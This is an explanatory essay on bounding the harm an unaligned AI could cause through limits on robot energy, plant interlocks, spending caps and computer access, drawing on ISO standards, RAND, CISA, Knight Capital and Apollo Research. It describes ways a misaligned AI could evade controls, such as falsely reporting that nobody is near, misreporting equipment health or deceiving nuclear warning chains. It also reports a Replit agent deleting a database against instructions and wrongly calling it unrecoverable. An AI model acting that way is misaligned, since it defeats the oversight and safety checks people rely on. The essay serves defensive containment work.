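Take a blow to the back of the hand. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives ISO's permitted force there as 280 newtons for a brief contact and 140 for a longer one, with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. ISO assigns a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg. Zanella and colleagues' example robot is the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg under ISO's rule, which adds the payload to half the mass of the moving parts. So

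μ = (5.5 × 0.6)/(5.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.54 kg

v = 280/√(0.54 × 75,000) ≈ 1.4 m/s

The arm may move at walking pace, and the hand absorbs about half a joule, the energy of an egg dropped from a metre.

A hand trapped against a table cannot recoil, so it absorbs all of the robot arm's kinetic energy. The reduced mass μ is then the robot's full 5.5 kg, and the permitted force falls to 140 newtons, which gives a speed limit of 0.22 m/s. ISO uses the lower force but keeps the formula for a hand that is free to move, so it allows 0.70 m/s. At that speed the arm carries about ten times the energy that the trapped hand can take without pain. Zanella and colleagues conclude that ISO's approach may underestimate the risk when a body part is trapped.

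If the robot cannot tell which part of the body it might hit, its installer has to assume it will hit the face. The Panda's limit then drops to about 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the face could be trapped. A robot that can reliably track people could sometimes move more than ten times as fast. Relying on tracking to gain speed is a good tradeoff with ordinary software but a poor one with an unaligned AI. If the AI also interprets the camera images, it can raise its own speed limit by reporting that nobody is near. A slow, fixed limit prevents this because it doesn't depend on what the robot reports.

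ISO revised its main robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. The revision left the contact limits in Annex M of part 2 unchanged, but it stopped treating any robot as collaborative in itself. The installer now has to design and check each application, including the tool and the task. According to The Robot Report, part 1 also has new safety-related cybersecurity requirements. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of part 2 that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. That speed is higher than the limits just worked out for a face or a trapped hand.

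### Giving a robot an energy budget

Some engineers limit the energy directly instead of the speed. They add an energy tank, a number in the controller's software equal to the energy the motors may still put into the arm. The controller subtracts the energy the motors deliver and scales down any command that would use more than remains.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, prove that this works for an arm that isn't touching anything. Let H be the arm's kinetic energy and T the energy left in the tank. Every joule that enters the arm leaves the tank, so H + T stays constant. If the tank starts with

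T(0) = H_max − H(0)

and never goes below zero, then H never exceeds H_max. (The real controller also keeps a tiny reserve, to avoid dividing by zero.) The proof makes no assumption about what the commands are for, so it holds for an unaligned AI as well as for a well-behaved one.

The energy-tank method assumes that all the energy comes through the tank. If someone pushes the arm in the direction it is moving, they add energy that didn't come from the tank, and the controller has to detect this and brake. Benzi and colleagues designed a variable damper to do this and tested the system in simulation.

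A tank can also sit beneath a control program that a robot has learned by trial and error. In *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025), a safety layer multiplies each command by a factor γ between 0 and 1, where

γ ≤ min(P_max/p, E/(p·Δt))

Here p is the power the command would deliver, P_max is the highest power allowed, E is the energy left in the tank and Δt is the length of one time step. If the command would deliver 20 watts and the limit is 5 watts, the layer passes on a quarter of the command. The second term brings the factor to zero as the tank empties.

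The size of the tank is hard to choose. The arm stops partway through its task if the tank holds too little energy. Zanella and colleagues point out that a tank with too much energy never restrains the arm and serves only to complete a proof, usually of passivity. A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it held at the start plus what it has received since. A passive robot can still injure someone by releasing a permitted amount of energy too quickly, and *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) also distinguishes passivity from safety. Newer designs therefore limit power too, although one that Zanella and colleagues review can strictly cap only one of the two at a given moment.

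*A General Approach to Achieving Stability and Safe Behavior* (Groothuis, Folkertsma and Stramigioli, 2018) puts the energy budget in the controller of each motor. The controller calculates the energy delivered by multiplying the torque it applies by how far the motor has turned. It needs no model of the rest of the robot, and it can keep tracking energy if the link to the main computer fails. An AI on the main computer could then request movements while a separate chip limited the energy available for them. This protection fails if the AI can reprogram the chip or refill the budget at will.

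Groothuis and colleagues contrast such electronic controls with low-power motors and slip clutches, which disengage mechanically under too much load. The mechanical limits reduce performance, but the electronic controls depend on how fast the controller reacts, so they are not strictly safe in every situation. For a robot that an unaligned AI might run, a slip clutch is usually worth the lost performance because software cannot change the load at which it slips.

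### What contact limits leave out

The half-joule limit assumes a fairly blunt arm. A sharper object concentrates the same force on a smaller area, which makes it more dangerous. In Zanella and colleagues' model, the permitted speed is proportional to the area of contact. If the arm picks up a tool whose tip has a hundredth of the assumed area, its speed limit near a hand falls from 1.4 metres per second to 1.4 centimetres per second. An installer who doesn't trust the AI has to set the speed for the sharpest object the arm can reach, which may make the robot too slow to be useful. Removing the sharp objects is often cheaper than running the robot that slowly.

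A slow arm can also do harm by dropping its load. If it lifts a 10 kg crate to 1.5 metres and lets go, the crate lands with about 147 joules, nearly 300 times the limit for a collision with the hand. The ISO (2025) standard apparently does not cover certain loads, such as molten metals, acids and radiating materials, or use in places open to the public. A household robot therefore needs further rules even if its arm meets every limit in Annex M.

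Limiting the energy of a robot's arm does not limit the hazardous materials it can reach, and these can cause harm long after the arm has moved. A kitchen robot can turn on a gas tap with very little force, or put the wrong tablets in a pillbox without touching anybody. The owner has to limit the gas and tablets separately, by locking them away or keeping less of them.

The limit also depends on the number of robots. Suppose 100,000 homes have the same model of robot, and each robot can kill at most one person. Ordinary faults would affect a few homes at a time. But if every robot runs the same AI and takes updates from the same server, the drawing from the previous section has an arrow from that server to all 100,000 robots, and the limit for the server is 100,000 deaths.

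In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an adversary's control. Their worst cases rely on energy or dangerous materials stored outside the robots. In one, hijacked vehicles and drones attack fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work. The robots' own kinetic energy would contribute little to the harm.

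The RAND team would give each robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They suggest limiting speed, range of motion and torque, and they would keep AGI out of the programs that control movement. Another proposal is to install updates only while a robot is at rest and wired to an authorized charging station. This would make it harder to hijack a moving robot, but a bad update from the manufacturer would still reach the whole fleet within a few days of charging. Updating a hundred robots first would catch many faults, but not an AI that behaves well until the rest have been updated. Vermeer and colleagues concede that most restrictions, if not all, have an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful.

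### Interlocks in industrial plant

Chemical plants and power stations contain far more energy than a robot arm, but their engineers have long experience of preventing a faulty controller from releasing it. One method is a hardwired interlock, a circuit that prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds. In a microwave oven, opening the door opens a switch in the power circuit, so the oven cannot heat, regardless of the signal its control chip sends. In a plant, an electric current may hold a fuel valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the current fails or a safety switch cuts it.

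Larger plants add a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves. If the pressure in a vessel passes a set value, this system shuts the process down independently of the main controller. Engineers rate such systems by how often they fail when needed. At safety integrity level 3, common in hazardous plants, the target is less than one failure in every 1,000 times the system is needed. That figure covers random faults, but an AI could search for a situation in which the system fails and deliberately bring it about. Operators therefore can't multiply the plant's maximum loss by one in 1,000 and treat the result as an upper limit on the expected loss.

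The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the best-known case of a missing interlock. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. The manufacturer had left out the hardware interlocks that protected patients on an earlier model, the Therac-20, and relied on software to do the same job. Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported in 1993 that the Therac-20 had a similar software fault, which blew fuses instead of causing overdoses.

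Safety systems also have to be separate in practice. In 2017 intruders got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware that researchers named Triton. The safety controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the programming position. The intruders' code caused a fault, the plant shut down safely, and the investigation uncovered the malware. The switch was a physical limit, but it depended on staff following the procedure of turning the key back. A relay with no network connection and no program would not have been vulnerable to this attack.

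Even an interlock that works perfectly prevents only the hazards its designer anticipated. At Leveson's chemical reactor, no rule required water to be flowing before catalyst was added. An AI could also do harm by repeatedly triggering the interlocks that shut a plant down. A shutdown is usually safe for a chemical process but may not be for a city's water pumps. The maximum loss for such a plant has to include the harm from a shutdown at the worst possible time.

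### Official guidance on AI in plant

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, published advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* asks operators to understand AI, consider whether their plant needs it, set up governance for it, and build in oversight and failsafes. It also says that large language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in such plant, because they are unreliable and sometimes invent information. It doesn't discuss models with hostile aims, but the same rule would keep an unaligned model from making those decisions.

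The agencies describe prediction models running close to the machines, for instance to detect anomalies, and language models running mostly in the business network on data exported from the plant. They recommend that operators push the data outward and give the AI no lasting connection back in, using one-way transfer where data has to cross into the business network. One-way transfer enforced by hardware is probably the strongest measure in the document, because it physically prevents an AI on the outside from sending a command to a valve.

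Some operators will want the AI to control equipment. CISA and its partners would allow this only with a person in the loop, and they warn that trouble can escalate before the operator notices. They also want every AI-run process to have ordinary automation or manual control as a fallback. That fallback may work less well each year because, as the agencies point out, people who rely on the AI can lose the skill to run the plant without it.

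One of the agencies' examples is an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. In a related example, such a system can read plant data but cannot change anything, so it cannot stop a generator. If misaligned, however, it could report that a failing generator was healthy, and the maintenance crew would leave it running. The agencies advise training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. Most of the limits in the document, including this one, are procedural, and all of them are voluntary.

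### Could an AI use the largest stores to end humanity?

Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks that more capable AI makes worse. RAND examined the extreme case in a study of May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

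A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. An upper limit on harm also depends on what an AI could do regardless of its motives, but it can cover harms short of extinction, which was their threshold.

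A RAND team found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The team could neither establish that pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. The main obstacle would be infecting communities that had isolated themselves. The clearest threat involved the climate. A few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but the team found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

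In every scenario the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these requirements would fail. If they are right, keeping it away from the physical systems is enough to prevent extinction, whatever its aims. But the requirements aren't independent. According to The Sociable, the team thought an AI attempting a biological attack would need capable robots or human help to act in the physical world. A persuasive enough AI may therefore obtain the physical control its operators withheld.

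The nuclear result also needs careful interpretation, because a war that killed billions would count as a negative finding in this study. So would a disease that killed 99.99% of people, because more than 800,000 would remain. The maximum loss from these stores is still far above any acceptable limit on harm.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once people had lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to reach the survivors. This is a fair reply to the argument that some communities would hold out, but it assumes the loss of control that limits on actuators are meant to prevent.

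Vermeer's recommendations include reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting heat-trapping chemicals and improving pandemic surveillance. The first two would reduce the stores of dangerous material, as Haddon's early strategies do, and would help even if no AI ever misbehaved.

### Who can launch a nuclear weapon?

A national leader orders the use of nuclear weapons and military crews carry out the order, with coded locks on many of the weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons. Russia, which has nearly half of the world's warheads, had made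 no comparable pledge by the end of 2024.

These are political statements without inspections, and their wording differs. The American text covers the information that reaches the president, while the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The difference matters because a leader who believes missiles are incoming may order a launch in good faith. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. A deceptive AI could produce a more convincing false warning.

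RAND's team considered three routes to nuclear use: a government puts AI into the decision chain, an AI deceives the people in the chain, or an AI takes control without authorization. A promise to keep humans in control addresses the first. To guard against the second, officials need warning sensors that the AI cannot alter and a way to compare their readings. The risk of the third depends on how well the launch systems are isolated, which a government cannot demonstrate with a promise.

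### Who could make enough greenhouse gas?

Chemical manufacturers control access to powerful greenhouse gases, subject to national regulation and treaties. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires its parties to cut production of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that trap heat strongly. It does not cover all powerful greenhouse gases.

The quantity needed in RAND's scenario gives some protection, because production on that scale is hard to hide. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. RAND's scenario needs more than 20,000 times those 13,000 tonnes. But detecting the CFC-11 rise took several years, and the response worked because scientists were already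 measuring the gas and governments were willing to act.

### Who checks orders for synthetic DNA?

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialized companies. Companies that screen their orders use software to compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff look into doubtful cases. These companies also check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

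Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen orders. The group estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary.

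Coverage of 80% protects less in DNA screening than in robotics. If four in five robots have weak motors, an AI that controls all of them can do roughly a fifth of the damage it could do if every motor were strong. But a buyer of dangerous DNA needs only one company that doesn't screen orders, and a small order for a pathogen that spreads can do as much harm as a large one. With benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, the machine's manufacturer decides whether orders are screened.

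Screening software can also fail to keep up with AI. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that it had missed some harmful sequences redesigned with AI tools. They worked with the software's developers on a patch, which caught most but not all of the missed sequences. An order that passes screening still delivers only DNA, which a person or a laboratory robot has to receive and work with. Laboratories that control who uses their equipment therefore provide a second check.

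## Can limits on money contain an AI?

Money can be used for more than any machine can because its holder can buy other actuators with it, such as a week of somebody's labour, a lorry-load of fuel or a thousand hours on rented computers. An AI that controls an account can lose the money or buy something dangerous with it. A spending cap limits exactly how much the AI can lose, but it limits dangerous purchases only loosely because some dangerous things are cheap.

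A list of permitted payees works better against dangerous purchases. The purchasing account in the warehouse example can pay only three suppliers, so the worst the AI can do with its $20,000 is buy far too much cardboard and tape. If one of those suppliers also sold gift cards, the list would hardly restrict the AI, which could trade the cards for almost anything.

Well before AI agents had accounts, stockbrokers had to limit how much automated systems could spend. One of these brokers, Knight Capital, had set a limit, but nothing enforced it.

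### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had asked for. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges. The router once used a function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped the child orders once the exchanges had filled the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counter without retesting the function. In July 2012, they wrote new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the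 eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, where it no longer received a signal to stop. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders in response to 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

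The account where these positions accumulated had a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the positions passed it in about a second, but no automatic control connected the limit to the router. Staff had to notice trouble themselves on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

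### Limits checked before the order leaves

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, 15c3-5, for brokers who trade directly on an exchange or give others access to one. The rule requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The thresholds apply "in the aggregate" to each customer and to the broker itself. The broker must also keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit. An AI's operator needs the same controls over the AI's transactions, including limits that the AI cannot raise.

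A rough calculation suggests that an automatic limit would have kept Knight's loss to about $7 million. If its systems had rejected orders once the unwanted positions reached $100 million, the router would have hit the limit after about 40 seconds. The estimate assumes that the loss would have been in the same proportion to the positions.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

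Even when a limit on orders works, it caps the size of a trading AI's positions but not always its losses. A share bought for $100 can lose at most $100, but a short seller has to buy the share back at whatever price it reaches. An operator who wants a firm limit on harm therefore has to stop the AI from selling short or borrowing.

### Stopping a whole market

Trading halts stop a release that has already begun. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, US exchanges suspend all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Separate rules pause a single stock for five minutes if its price moves too far too fast.

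The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) contains the New York Stock Exchange's account of the four times the market-wide halt took effect in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the opening bell. In all four halts, trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to halt trading in futures on the index manually, which took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in that time. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

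A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had calmed the market and caused no harm. Four halts in ten days are weak evidence, especially as the Federal Reserve was intervening in the same period. A halt doesn't limit how far the market can fall. The index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, including 12% down on 16 March. A halt does give people time to work out what is happening, which Knight's staff never had. To halt an AI's spending in the same way, operators would need every bank and exchange it uses to respond to one signal.

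### How AI agents pay in 2026

Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) notes that four standards for payments by AI agents appeared within about a year. Card networks also have their own schemes. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced a service for small automated payments in which every agent has an identifying credential and software enforces spending limits set by the agent's owner.

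The most explicit limits are in AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol. Google developed it and gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. The user signs a mandate, a digital permission to spend within constraints. The constraints listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include the amount, payees, dates and a total budget. One example mandate permits up to $200 at a single merchant and expires after an hour.

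AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. No language model may run the screen on which the user approves a mandate, and deterministic code must check each payment against that mandate. The check is therefore a passive measure, which an AI cannot get past by persuasion. But signing is an active measure, because the agent drafts the mandate and the user has to read it. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, evidently in dollars. A programmer who confuses the two could also set the limit a hundred times too high.

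An agent can stay within its spending limit and still do something its owner didn't authorize. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a firm that approves a renewal with a named supplier, after which its agent finds a cheaper quote elsewhere. In the same article, 57% of surveyed finance chiefs said they require two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments. These checks are practical for large invoices but not for the tiny payments agents make to other software. CryptoSlate estimates that a human confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents if the person's time is worth $25 an hour, while the purchase itself may cost one cent.

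### Wallets with no bank behind them

Many of these tiny payments use x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web request with cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a secret number, called the private key, and whoever has it can spend the money. A program can create a wallet in a fraction of a second without giving a name or asking a bank. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) points out that no human approves an x402 payment and that the public registries of agents' owners are voluntary and unverified.

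Hodge found that 99.6% of the money paid through x402 was in USDC, a token that the company Circle issues and redeems for dollars. Circle can still block an address from moving USDC, but it has no control over the money once the holder has swapped the tokens for bitcoin. A wallet's owner can also keep the money in a program on the blockchain that enforces a daily cap, and give the AI a key that works only within the cap. This cap is as passive as a bank's own limit, but it covers only the money in that wallet.

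So far the sums are small. Hodge counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments between May 2025 and September 2026, an average of about 26 cents. After removing self-payments and other suspicious flows, he was left with $25.6 million. He attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of that to AI agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, and the rest to ordinary scripts. Even the higher figure is less than Knight lost in an average 15 seconds of its failure. Hodge concedes that his test may miss agents that repeatedly pay one service the same price, and the count also leaves out agents that pay by card.

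### One cap for a thousand agents

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents and lets each spend $500 a day. Together they can spend $500,000 a day, so if someone checks the statements once a week, the firm can lose $3.5 million before anybody notices. If the agents all run the same AI, as the household robots do, this can happen without any conspiracy among them.

The firm needs a cap on the total as well. With n agents, a cap of c dollars a day on each, a cap of C dollars a day on all of them together, and D days between checks,

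loss ≤ D × min(n·c, C)

If about 20 agents need their full $500 on a normal day, they spend $10,000, so the firm can set C at twice that, $20,000. This lowers its maximum weekly loss to $140,000. The cap on each agent is still useful because it stops one faulty agent from using up the whole budget. But if agents can start other agents, n is unbounded and only C limits the loss.

The same problem arises whenever a cap applies to something that can multiply. Dakota, a payments company, requires customers who add a payee to an agent's permissions to also set a total ceiling. Otherwise, each new payee would come with its own budget. An AP2 budget covers only one mandate, so a user who signs ten $1,000 mandates has permitted $10,000 in spending.

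If 1,000 agents request payments at the same moment and the ledger checks each request against the same old total, it will approve them all, even if together they exceed the limit. The ledger has to deduct each payment before releasing it, as the energy tank in a robot's controller subtracts each joule. Knight's position limits had a similar gap, because they did not count orders that the firm had sent but the exchanges had not yet filled.

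### Can an AI earn its own money?

A cap limits the money an operator gives an AI, but an AI that could earn its own would depend less on the operator's. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. Simon Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

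Claudius's net worth fell from around $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reported that Claudius did some tasks well, such as finding suppliers of unusual goods, but concluded that Anthropic would not hire it to run a vending business.

A second phase used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager and a way to collect payment before ordering. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business became profitable. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* who tried the system in late 2025 persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock and to buy a PlayStation 5. The columnist Joanna Stern wrote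 that the system ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

These losses stayed small because the accounts were small. The trials are weaker evidence about how much an AI can earn, because Anthropic has since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones. Even modest profits can add up if an AI reinvests them. At 5% a week, $1,000 would grow to about $160,000 in two years.

Operators can prevent this by moving the revenue every night to an account the AI cannot reach. They also have to cap the AI's spending, not just its losses. If the AI's shop earns $1 million and spends $1 million, its balance never falls below $0, but the AI has still made $1 million of purchases that it could use to do harm.

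### Money from outside the cap

The operator's cap does not apply to money that reaches an account the operator doesn't control. If X is the amount that arrives there, the AI can spend up to

D × C + X

and the operator chooses only C and, by checking more often, D. An AI could increase X by selling its services from a wallet it had created for itself. It could also steal, and a single theft can be enormous: in February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. People may also simply give it money, as admirers of one chatbot have already done.

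An AI could also borrow money, and cryptocurrency loans may require neither collateral nor a credit check. A flash loan is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay it, the whole transaction fails. In April 2022, someone used flash loans of about $1 billion to buy a temporary voting majority in Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, and then voted to transfer the project's reserves to themselves. The attack cost Beanstalk about $182 million. The damage such a transaction can do can't be estimated from the small balance needed to start it.

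An operator can't cap an AI's spending without help from banks, exchanges and sellers, who control the transactions and may refuse to deal with a customer they can't identify. Their refusal would slow an AI trying to rent a building, but software that sells computing time for cryptocurrency may never ask who the buyer is.

### Can an AI own property or a company?

An AI is not a legal person in the United States, so it cannot own property or open a bank account in its own name. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI by law in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred legal personhood for AI in 2024.

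Newer bills are more detailed. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would prevent an AI from owning real estate, financial accounts or intellectual property, and from serving as a company's director or manager. It would also make the system's owners or users responsible for harm the AI causes. That would partly settle the question, raised in Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, of whether the user, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing.

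An AI may be able to get around these limits through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. It would be simpler for a person to stay on as the owner and do what the AI suggests, and none of these laws clearly prevents that.

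Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that denying AI systems property is a mistake, because an AI able to own things and make contracts would have a reason to trade peacefully with people and something to lose if it didn't. Property rights could help with an AI that values what money buys, but they would also increase the resources the AI controls. An operator trying to cap the harm from an AI with unknown aims cannot assume that it would be deterred by the risk of losing money.

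Personhood laws have the most effect where money passes through an institution that checks names, and little effect on money controlled by a private key. Under the Ohio bill, a court could rule that a wallet filled by an AI belongs to the AI's owner, but the owner couldn't spend the money if only the AI had the key.

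## Can limits on computer access contain an AI?

An AI reaches most stores of energy and other resources through other computers. It spends money through a bank's software and opens valves through a plant's controller, so whoever sets its logins and network connections largely determines the most harm it can do. Security engineers developed standard limits on access long before AI agents existed, because employees and intruders misuse logins too.

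| Limit | What it does | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives a login only the access its task needs | The number of stores within reach |
| Short-lived credentials | Make a login expire after minutes or hours | The time a misused login can do damage |
| Separated networks | Remove the connection between two groups of computers | The number of stores within reach, by breaking chains of access |
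| List of permitted tools | Blocks every program that isn't on the list | The number of accesses the AI starts with |
| Read-only access | Lets the AI see data but not change it | The maximum loss from that data, down to the harm a leak could do |
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | Holds an action back until a person agrees | The maximum loss, but only if the person would refuse |

Suppose the firm with the frozen-food warehouse gives its AI an ordinary staff login to the office server, but no arm, purchasing account or email. The figures here are again made up. The server holds stock records that would cost $200,000 to rebuild and a file with the password to the $2 million main account. It also has a link to the controller of the ammonia plant, where a release could ruin $5 million of food and kill 40 people. The upper limit on the harm is therefore $7.2 million and 40 lives.

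If the firm disconnects the plant from the office network, the limit falls to $2.2 million and no deaths. Restricting the login to the stock records then lowers it to $200,000. If the firm also makes the records read-only, the AI can no longer erase or falsify them, which leaves only the cost of a leak, say $30,000. Read-only access alone would not have protected the $2 million, because the AI could have read the password and used it at the bank.

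Short-lived credentials limit harm that takes time, such as an AI leaking records a few at a time. A login that lasts 90 days gives the AI 2,160 times as long to do this as one that lasts an hour. A short expiry does little to stop an AI from deleting a database, which takes seconds, and it does nothing if the AI can renew the login itself.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 business executives, although its user had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but the user recovered it. Requiring the user to confirm such actions might have prevented the deletion if the user had read the request. A backup that the AI cannot alter protects the data even if the user approves a deletion without reading the request. A firm that makes such a backup every night can lose at most one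 day's entries, but a backup does not prevent leaks.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, turn limits of this kind into a proposal for policymakers. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Researchers don't yet agree on which abilities would let an AI escape human control, or on how strong those abilities would have to be, so rules based on abilities are hard to write. The Apollo team would therefore limit three things outside the model:

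- its deployment context, meaning the task and the setting in which it works
- its affordances, meaning the resources and openings it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection
- its permissions, meaning what it may do with those affordances

An AI that can open a social media site but isn't allowed to post there has an affordance without a permission. Even with permission, an AI cannot post if it has no connection to the site. The context in which an AI is used also matters, because an armed force could use one AI to transliterate archive documents and another to select targets, and a malfunction in the second would do far more harm.

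For every affordance, Stix and colleagues want the deployer to ask whether the task needs it and then to consider every action it could enable. Removing unneeded affordances removes arrows from the drawing of access, and considering the possible actions amounts to estimating L, the maximum loss. They classify critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes settings, where a deployer should also check whether one failure could set off others. They would reject some uses whatever the benefits, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly links the severity of a loss of control to the importance of the systems an AI interacts with, which corresponds to L, and to the AI's permissions, which help determine what is reachable.

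It is feasible to consider every action an AI could take with a tool that looks up how many boxes are in stock, but nobody can do this for an email account or a web browser. The proposal also does not quantify the harm that remains, so a firm could follow every step without learning whether it had limited the harm to $30,000 or $7 million.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo doubt that such limits will last. Restricting an AI makes it less useful, and a more capable AI may find a way around the limits or persuade people to widen its access. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong with it. They recommend their limits for now and the near future.

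### What the Singapore meeting recommended

More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes, contributed to a consensus on AI safety research that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Among other measures, they recommend restricting an agent's direct influence on the world by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the rest of the computer and the network.

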